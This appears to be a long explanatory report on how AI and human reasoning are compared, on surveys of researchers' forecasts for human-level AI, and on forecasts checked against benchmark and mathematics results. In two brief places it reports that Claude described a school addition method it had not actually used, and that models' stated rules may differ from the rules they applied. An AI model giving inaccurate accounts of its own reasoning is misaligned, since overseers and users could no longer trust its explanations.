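A solver can get the right answer from the wrong rule, for example by deleting the third letter of ijkkl when the intended rule is to delete the repeated letter. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, including o3, do this. They gave people and models puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of fairly simple grid puzzles built around ideas such as inside and outside or top and bottom. Both groups had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether the rule captured the intended idea.

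When the models received the grids as text, the best ones matched people's accuracy. But their rules often relied on surface features that happened to fit the examples, and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. For example, if the intended rule is "keep the shape on top", but the top shape in every example also has the higher-numbered colour, a model that reads colours as numbers might choose the higher number, which is unlikely to occur to a person looking at red and blue shapes.

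The result was nearly the reverse when the models received the grids as pictures. Their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules were right, and they often failed to apply them correctly. Counting only correct grids therefore overestimates how well the models understand the intended ideas when the grids are given as text, and underestimates it when they are given as pictures.

A high score is weak evidence of human-like abstraction, both for this reason and because very different systems can achieve one. The winner of the 2020 contest searched through hand-written operations. One entry in the 2026 competition was a network of only 76 million weights, trained from scratch. It scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the private leaderboard. The network is much smaller than a leading language model, and o3, which was trained on a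 large part of what people have written, scored about 3%.

Solving a puzzle with an unusual rule is also weak evidence that abstraction is missing. The rule "delete the third letter" is an abstraction, since it applies to any string of three or more letters, and nothing in the puzzle excludes it. It is worse than "remove the repeat" only if it gives the wrong answer for strings like mmnop. A model also may not have used the rule it states, whether that rule is a shortcut or the intended one. For example, Claude described the method taught in school for 36 + 59 when it had used another.

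The better test, which Lewis and Mitchell applied to letter strings, is to change the puzzle so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. If a model keeps giving the intended answer across many such changes, it has the abstraction in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour, even if it represents the idea in a form no person would recognise. ARC-AGI-3 partly works this way because its later levels combine earlier rules in new situations, so the best scores on it are stronger evidence of abstraction than the same scores on the first two versions would be.

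### Zenil's test of compression

Hector Zenil and colleagues proposed a different kind of test, SuperARC, in 2025. It is based on the idea that understanding a sequence means finding a short program that produces it. For example, a program can produce 0101010101010101 by repeating "01" eight times, and when such a sequence is long, the program is shorter than the digits themselves. A program that just prints the digits also reproduces the sequence, but it doesn't use any pattern. Models taking the test have to continue sequences and find programs that generate them.

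Zenil and colleagues found that language models did poorly once the sequences became more complex, and that newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. They concluded that the models depended on memorised patterns. A system based on Zenil's own earlier work did better on short sequences of zeros and ones.

The comparison heavily favours that system, which estimates how simple a short sequence is by looking it up in a table. Zenil's group built the table in advance by running huge numbers of very small programs and recording what they produced. Because the system itself relies on stored results, comparing language models with it is an odd way to show that they merely memorise. Most people would also struggle to find the shortest program for an irregular row of digits, so failing the test doesn't distinguish machines from people. The test is a fair measure of one mathematical skill,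 and the models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

### Everyday inference with "if"

A machine can also differ from people by being more literal. If someone says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", most listeners assume they won't get the money unless they mow it. That doesn't strictly follow, because the speaker might pay for some other reason. In "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", however, the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry.

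In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave such sentences to 313 people and 25 models in four languages. When the condition was false, people made the expected inference about the lawn more than 88% of the time and the one about the pizza 57% of the time. Models did much worse overall. About half, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to strict logic. Another eight treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected inference about the lawn but implies that there is pizza only if someone is hungry. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the others.

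Few models switched between the two readings as people do. This is good evidence that they handled these sentences differently, but it is less clearly a failure. Strictly, one can't tell the answer to the question about the lawn, but Morosi and colleagues marked that response wrong because they were testing for the human reading. Even people missed the expected pizza reading in more than two cases out of five. The models also got only a line or two of context with each sentence, and the researchers tested them in October and November 2025, before the current generation came out.

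The linguist Shalom Lappin reviewed similar comparisons in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) and concluded that models often match or beat people on language tasks but process the material differently. In one of his examples, people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after seeing a picture. The picture had little effect on people's ratings, but it pulled one model's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Lappin suggests that people filter out information they don't need, while models keep it and it affects their answers.

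A test can easily exaggerate a difference between people and models. Several older models did worse than chance at choosing the verb in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that only the people in these experiments had received instructions. When he first gave a model called Chinchilla two example sentences, its smaller version did at least as well as people, and its larger version did better than them on almost every kind of sentence.

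Lappin is more doubtful about reasoning. He argues that models rely on recognising patterns and do worse when a problem departs from what they were trained on. Most of his evidence for this comes from systems such as BERT, a 2018 model, and GPT-4o. One study he cites found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse on reworded planning problems as the number of items grew. The study had no human participants, so it can't show that people would have done better.

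## Surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive

Each of these experiments tests one kind of thinking, so none shows when a machine will match people at all kinds. To find out, journalists and researchers have mostly asked experts to name a year. The answers range from a few years to several centuries and depend heavily on who answers and what counts as success.

### Panels and interviews in 2017 and 2018

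For IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the magazine put its questions to ten technologists and writers. Most of them said when they thought computers would be as capable as the brain:

| Respondent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | By 2029 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, neural network researcher | Soon |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A small number of decades is credible |
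| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Perhaps 20 to 50 years |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds |
| Robin Hanson, economist | About a century by copying brains, otherwise two to four centuries |

The experts gave dates for different kinds of machine. Brooks changed the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Common definitions of AGI don't require consciousness, so he might have given an earlier date for AGI. Marcus gave a date for machines that could read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people, and pointed out that computers were already far better than brains at arithmetic and memory.

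They also imagined very different machines. Hanson's early date was for brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Such a machine would presumably reason as a person does, and Hanson expected it one to three centuries before a machine designed by engineers. Marcus expected human-level reading and reasoning alongside superhuman calculation, and thought the techniques might be fairly different from those of 2017. Schmidhuber predicted that machines would be curious and have their own goals, and that most of them would be more interested in space than in people.

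Schmidhuber based his "soon" on the price of computing, which he said had fallen tenfold every five years since the first working computer 75 years earlier. At that rate, the price had fallen by a factor of a million billion. Extrapolating this trend can show when a computer with the raw power of a brain will be cheap, but not when someone will write a program that uses that power well. Bostrom told the magazine that progress in algorithms was harder to predict than progress in hardware.

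In August 2018, two companies polled people attending a conference on human-level AI in Prague. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, 37% expected it within ten years, another 28% thought it would take twenty, and 2% said never. Attendees of such a conference probably take human-level AI more seriously than most of their colleagues do. The companies' heads were also optimistic. Marek Rosa of GoodAI was confident it could happen "any day", and Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET thought it was less than ten years away.

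On the last day, some speakers guessed when human-level AI would arrive, partly as a joke. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist then at Uber, said it would take between 20 and 2,000 years. Goertzel picked his sixtieth birthday, 8 December 2026, which is three days away as of 5 December.

Martin Ford got much later dates that year when he interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence*. He asked each for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. The Verge (2018) reports that 18 answered, with an average of 2099. Only Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200) let Ford attach their names to their dates. Theirs were also the two most extreme answers, but without them the average would still be about 2097.

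Ford's interviewees also disagreed about method. Those who worked on neural networks mostly expected neural networks to lead to AGI, while others thought AGI would also need symbolic logic, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit statements. A machine that used symbolic logic would be much easier to compare with a person, because people could read its rules.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Ford that it was futile to estimate the date. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms, and by Russell's account Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The story is a good warning against assuming something is far off because nobody knows how to do it. But the missing ideas can also take a very long time, as with fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s.

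### Whom AI Impacts asks

The views of a few famous people can't represent a field of many thousands. AI Impacts tries to reach everyone in the field who publishes, and ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at leading venues in the previous year. These were two conferences in 2022, and five conferences and a journal in 2023.

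Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how the team tries to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents get about $50. Even so, only 17% of those invited took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the 2024 round, according to Portfolio (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

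Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, and they bias the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The team found one such difference for timelines. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who responded expected HLMI sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

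Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. A small group of enthusiasts is therefore unlikely to have produced the results, but most of the answers come from people who hadn't thought very hard about the question.

### From three answers to one date

Respondents don't simply name a year for HLMI. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. In both cases AI Impacts ends up with three points, each a year and a probability. It fits a curve called a gamma distribution to them, then averages everyone's curves to find the year with a 50% chance. Here is the averaging with three invented respondents:

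| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Sceptic | 0% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 23% | 41% | 53% | 73% |

The average reaches 50% a few years before 2060. The optimist's answer raises it well above the moderate's in 2035, and the sceptic's answer lowers it below the moderate's in 2100. Averaging forecasts that disagree therefore produces a wider spread of dates than a typical respondent's forecast. The average can show a substantial chance of arrival within a decade even if most respondents think that very unlikely.

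A few very large answers can distort the average of respondents' forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. When asked how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000.

Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year to the average, though he has very low confidence that it is better. He also found that the gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, often can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But using a more flexible curve barely changed the combined date, so the choice of curve affects the result much less than the choice of question does.

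Even the two ways of asking for the three points give different results. In 2023, the combined forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away for people asked to name years, and 34 years away for people asked to name probabilities. In the raw answers, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs.

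### How the date moved from 2061 to 2042

These are the dates from the four rounds, with the 2016 and 2024 figures for every task as Portfolio gives them:

| Asked in | Respondents | 50% chance, every task (HLMI) | Wait | 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
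| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers moved their forecast for HLMI from 2061 to 2042, which is 19 years earlier. Because eight years also passed, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18.

Almost all of the revision came after the 2022 survey. The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and by another five by the end of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after the 2022 survey closed, and this very likely contributed to the jump. The larger sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain it, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

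A trend in researchers' opinions can't be extrapolated to predict when HLMI will arrive. If the expected wait kept falling by six years for every year that passes, as it did between 2023 and 2024, it would reach zero at the end of 2027. But a researcher who could tell in advance that next year's news would make her date five years earlier should move it now. The HLMI date has so far moved only towards the present, which suggests that the earlier answers were too cautious, although most of the movement may reflect a single surprise.

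AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in 2016. By 2023, researchers' expected dates for 15 of those tasks had moved later, even though the expected date for AI to do everything had moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for single tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. AI has since done many of these tasks sooner than forecast.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date without asking anyone to imagine HLMI. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in a respondent's six years there, and none before that, it would need another 18 years at the same pace. The middle projection was 19 years from 2023, or 2042, the same date respondents gave a year later when asked directly. The method ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents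 said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. But the last area to reach human level may take much longer than the typical one.

### Every task and every occupation

In 2024, the dates researchers gave for when AI could do every task and every occupation were 56 years apart. That gap is nearly three times the 19 years by which researchers revised the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2016 and 2024. If the two questions are really about the same event, the gap is a very large framing effect, which is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks about.

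Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions ask only about what is feasible. Grace and colleagues mention several other possibilities:

- People who get the occupation question first estimate dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date.
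- Only the question about tasks rules out major disruption to science, so people answering the other one may allow for wars or bans.
- Respondents may not see an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They may think, for instance, that a nurse does something beyond the sum of the tasks in the job description.

The hardest-job explanation seems the most convincing, because it describes something that respondents actually had to do before answering.

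The missing assumption about science could explain some of the delay, but presumably few researchers think a war or a ban is likely enough to add 50 years.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents had thought about the consequences at all. Taken literally, the 2023 answers imply that machines will do everything, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people, but will take another two generations to master some occupations. But AI Impacts gives most of its questions to random subsets of respondents, so the forecasts for these two milestones come largely from different people, and few individuals may have contradicted themselves.

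Adamczewski found that the HLMI result, which gives the earlier date, had received far more coverage than the one about occupations, and he recommends combining them. With his other changes, the combined 2023 data give a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quoted that range than any single year. Combining the results stops people from picking the date that suits them, but if one of the questions measures researchers' beliefs badly, averaging the two doesn't correct the error.

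Researchers also disagree widely, which the combined figure doesn't show. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. On the occupation question, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%.

### Whether the machines could explain themselves

AI Impacts defines HLMI by what machines can do, so a forecast of 2042 doesn't imply any particular way of reasoning. Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about how machines reason in 2023, when they asked whether users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. About 61% of respondents put the chance at 40% or less, and 20% thought it likely or very likely.

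The result fits Anthropic's later finding that Claude described adding two numbers by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. It doesn't quite show that researchers expect AI to reason in ways alien to people, because a system could reason much as people do and still explain its reasoning badly, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

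AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

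The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Without that assumption, the experts give human-level AI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which implies a 50% chance by around 2057.

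The panel's date is later than 2042, though there are two reasons to expect an earlier one. AGI of this kind should by definition be easier to build than HLMI, because it doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. The panel also answered more than a year after the last AI Impacts respondents, when AI was much stronger. The later date may be partly due to the panel including economists and other people who don't build AI, and the question itself may also have contributed.

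### Forecasting what a panel will say

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. Forecasters use indirect questions like this when no measurement can settle the matter, because votes can be counted.

In an earlier question of this type, from its first report, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the percentage of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that it will happen.

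Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although the first expert thinks there is no chance of rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction was right, but it leaves the original figure much less informative, since nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from it.

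The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this fault, because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of a share. However, the forecast date is still when people will agree that AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by eight years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2048. Such a delay is quite plausible given the disputes over current systems, and it would make the published median later than the date when the experts expect the technology.

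### Whether current methods are enough

Another survey, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, asked researchers about the route to AGI without asking when it would arrive. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That month, The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' claims about imminent human-level AI as marketing.

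The AAAI result is only weak evidence that AGI is far away, though people often cite it for that. Someone who expects a crucial new idea next year and someone who expects none for fifty years would both say that scaling is insufficient. What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length was new when the survey came out, and some researchers would call the progress since then scaling, while others would call it a new method.

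In a different survey of AI researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) covered the following month, 51% said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question didn't mention a date either. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can believe both that AGI is coming and that today's methods won't lead to it.

In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. In total, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive by late 2031. Only 3.9% said it was impossible. Yet 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

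Because 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have said both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it would arrive within five years or already had. They evidently don't think that needing a breakthrough means a long wait.

Only 103 people responded to the Cybernews survey. Even if they had been picked at random, the share of the whole field who think AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. They also answered just after a burst of publicity. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there", though neither defined AGI.

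### Missing researchers and old answers

The AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent the people building the most capable systems. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks so too, because leading companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds people to survey. Researchers at these companies know about unreleased models and see how much of their own work AI already does.

Researchers at AI companies might well give earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical that AI would bring explosive growth. But company staff aren't neutral, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to take a job building it, and those who hold shares in their employer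 gain if investors agree with them.

Including AI company researchers in proportion to their numbers wouldn't change the combined date much. Suppose that survey respondents give HLMI a 35% chance of arriving by 2035, that company researchers would give it 80%, and that company researchers make up a tenth of the field. Including them raises the average only to 39.5%. Getting a much earlier date would require giving their opinions more weight than other people's, and whether they deserve it depends on whether their inside knowledge outweighs their bias.

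Survey answers are also old by the time most people read them. AI Impacts asked its latest questions in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) had to use 2047 as the most recent date from a large survey, although respondents had given it in October 2023. The review contrasts that date with the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, which fall in the 2030s. Markets can move within hours of a new result. Grace and colleagues note that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

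A new AI Impacts survey would probably give a date before 2042, but the last survey's age can't be the main reason that experts' dates are later than the markets', because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still said 2050 in the spring of 2026. The panel's members also seem to change their minds slowly. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Nine months later, the average among experts who answered both times had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06.

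## Forecasts about mathematics and software, checked against results

Forecasters have predicted when AI would win a particular medal or reach a particular test score, and many of those predictions can now be checked against what happened. Most of them concern mathematics and software, where it is usually easy to tell whether an answer is right. A predicted date for AGI can't be checked until AGI arrives or the date passes.

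### School mathematics and the Olympiad

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best language model got 6.9% of them right, and a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, arranged a forecasting contest with cash prizes. The forecasters expected AI to reach about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what they had expected three years later.

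At about the same time, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, were arguing about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in more sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky did. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about, and chose an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

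A common way to score such forecasts is by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast probability. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.92² = 0.85 | 0.08² = 0.006 |
| 16% | 0.84² = 0.71 | 0.16² = 0.026 |

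Both men scored badly, since an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky did better, but a single result can't show that he was the better forecaster. If each had repeated his forecast for twenty such events and only one had happened, Christiano would have done better, with an average score of 0.048 to Yudkowsky's 0.060. Their averages would be equal if such events happened 12% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

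Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one, which is a modest shift.

### FrontierMath

By then AI models were scoring close to the maximum on MATH, so researchers had moved to harder tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath from several hundred original problems with answers that a computer can check. When it came out in late 2024, the best models solved 2% of the problems.

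In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the benchmark. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, so the figure may overstate o3's ability. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's best score was 18.7%. By the end of 2025 the top score was 40.7%, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

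Binksmith and colleagues had asked 421 people to forecast the score at the end of 2025. The median answer, 40%, was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

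Longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. AI reached 90% more than three years ahead of that date.

A high score still leaves some doubt about what a model can do. Epoch AI rates about a quarter of the problems as undergraduate level, half as graduate level and the rest as research level. A solver can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without proving it. Every problem also has a known answer, and solving unsolved problems could be much harder.

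### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. AI solved two more in the autumn of 2026.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, contains a proof that the speed can grow without limit. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one solves it. OpenAI's system proved the two that allow an external force. An OpenAI model also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language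 that lets a computer check every step.

The other is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from a known set of simple cases, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function is closely tied to how often prime numbers occur, and if he was right, the primes stay about as close to their expected frequency as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs.

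On 6 October, OpenAI published 706 results at once. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and which mathematicians regarded as a step towards proving it.

Few forecasters expected any of this so soon:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
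| Median expert on the 2025 panel | AI solves one or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 |
| Superforecasters, after Navier–Stokes | Someone solves another one | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus, just before the proof | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |
| Terence Tao, October 2026 | AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis | "maybe 2050" |

The superforecasters' figure comes from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and the last two appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao, a Fields medallist who had followed AI in mathematics closely, spoke 35 days before Alpöge's announcement.

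A specialist can be right about every method he knows of and still misjudge when a problem will be solved. In August, Claude modestly increased the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. As far as anyone can tell, he was right about those approaches, because Alpöge and Claude used a different one.

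The panel's 60% forecast gets a good score, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, which scores below 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, which scores above 0.49. The scores don't measure timing. An expert who expected AI to solve its first Millennium problem in 2039 could have given the same probability as one who expected it in 2027, and would get the same score.

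The researchers' median of 2054 is harder to judge. It implies an even chance that the event comes sooner, so an early arrival doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong. An arrival in 2026 still counts against it relative to a forecast with an earlier median, which would usually have given 2026 a higher probability. How much it counts depends on how much probability the researchers gave to the early years.

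Two hypothetical researchers could both name 2054, with one giving a 10% chance of an answer by the end of 2026 and the other giving 0.5%. The first researcher's squared error is 0.81 and the second's is 0.99, although the first thought the actual outcome was twenty times as likely. If a researcher believed the chance was the same every year, a median wait of 30 years would imply about a 4% chance of an answer within the 21 months it took. An outcome with a 4% chance is surprising, but good forecasters are sometimes surprised to that degree too.

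The early arrivals of Navier–Stokes, the 706 results and the Riemann hypothesis are closer to one large forecasting error than to hundreds of small ones. They all came from closely related advances in a few companies' models, so anyone who missed the general improvement would have missed all of them. A run of early arrivals would be stronger evidence against the forecasts if the events were independent, because ten independent events with accurate median dates would all arrive early only about once in a thousand times.

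The same caution applies to correct forecasts. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won with about six weeks left. His win doesn't show that an even chance was a reasonable estimate when he made the bet.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The survey by Binksmith and colleagues also covered software. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the organisers found most of their respondents through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. In its review of the results, Epoch AI gives these figures for the end of 2025:

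| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended AI research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
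| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The forecasters did quite well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, partly because some expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some may have started from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3, which the organisers didn't count because o3 had five attempts at each problem.

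About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. OpenAI's share of it was four months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from the correct starting point gives at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8 times. Even people who expected machines to outdo human workers within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

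Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A good record on one-year benchmark forecasts is therefore little help in judging which AGI dates in the surveys to believe. Two people can expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades about how far a machine with those scores is from doing a whole job.

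### Time horizons on software tasks

Most benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR finds it roughly like this:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours.
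2. It pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take.
3. It has the model try each task several times and checks the results.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
5. It reads off the time at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

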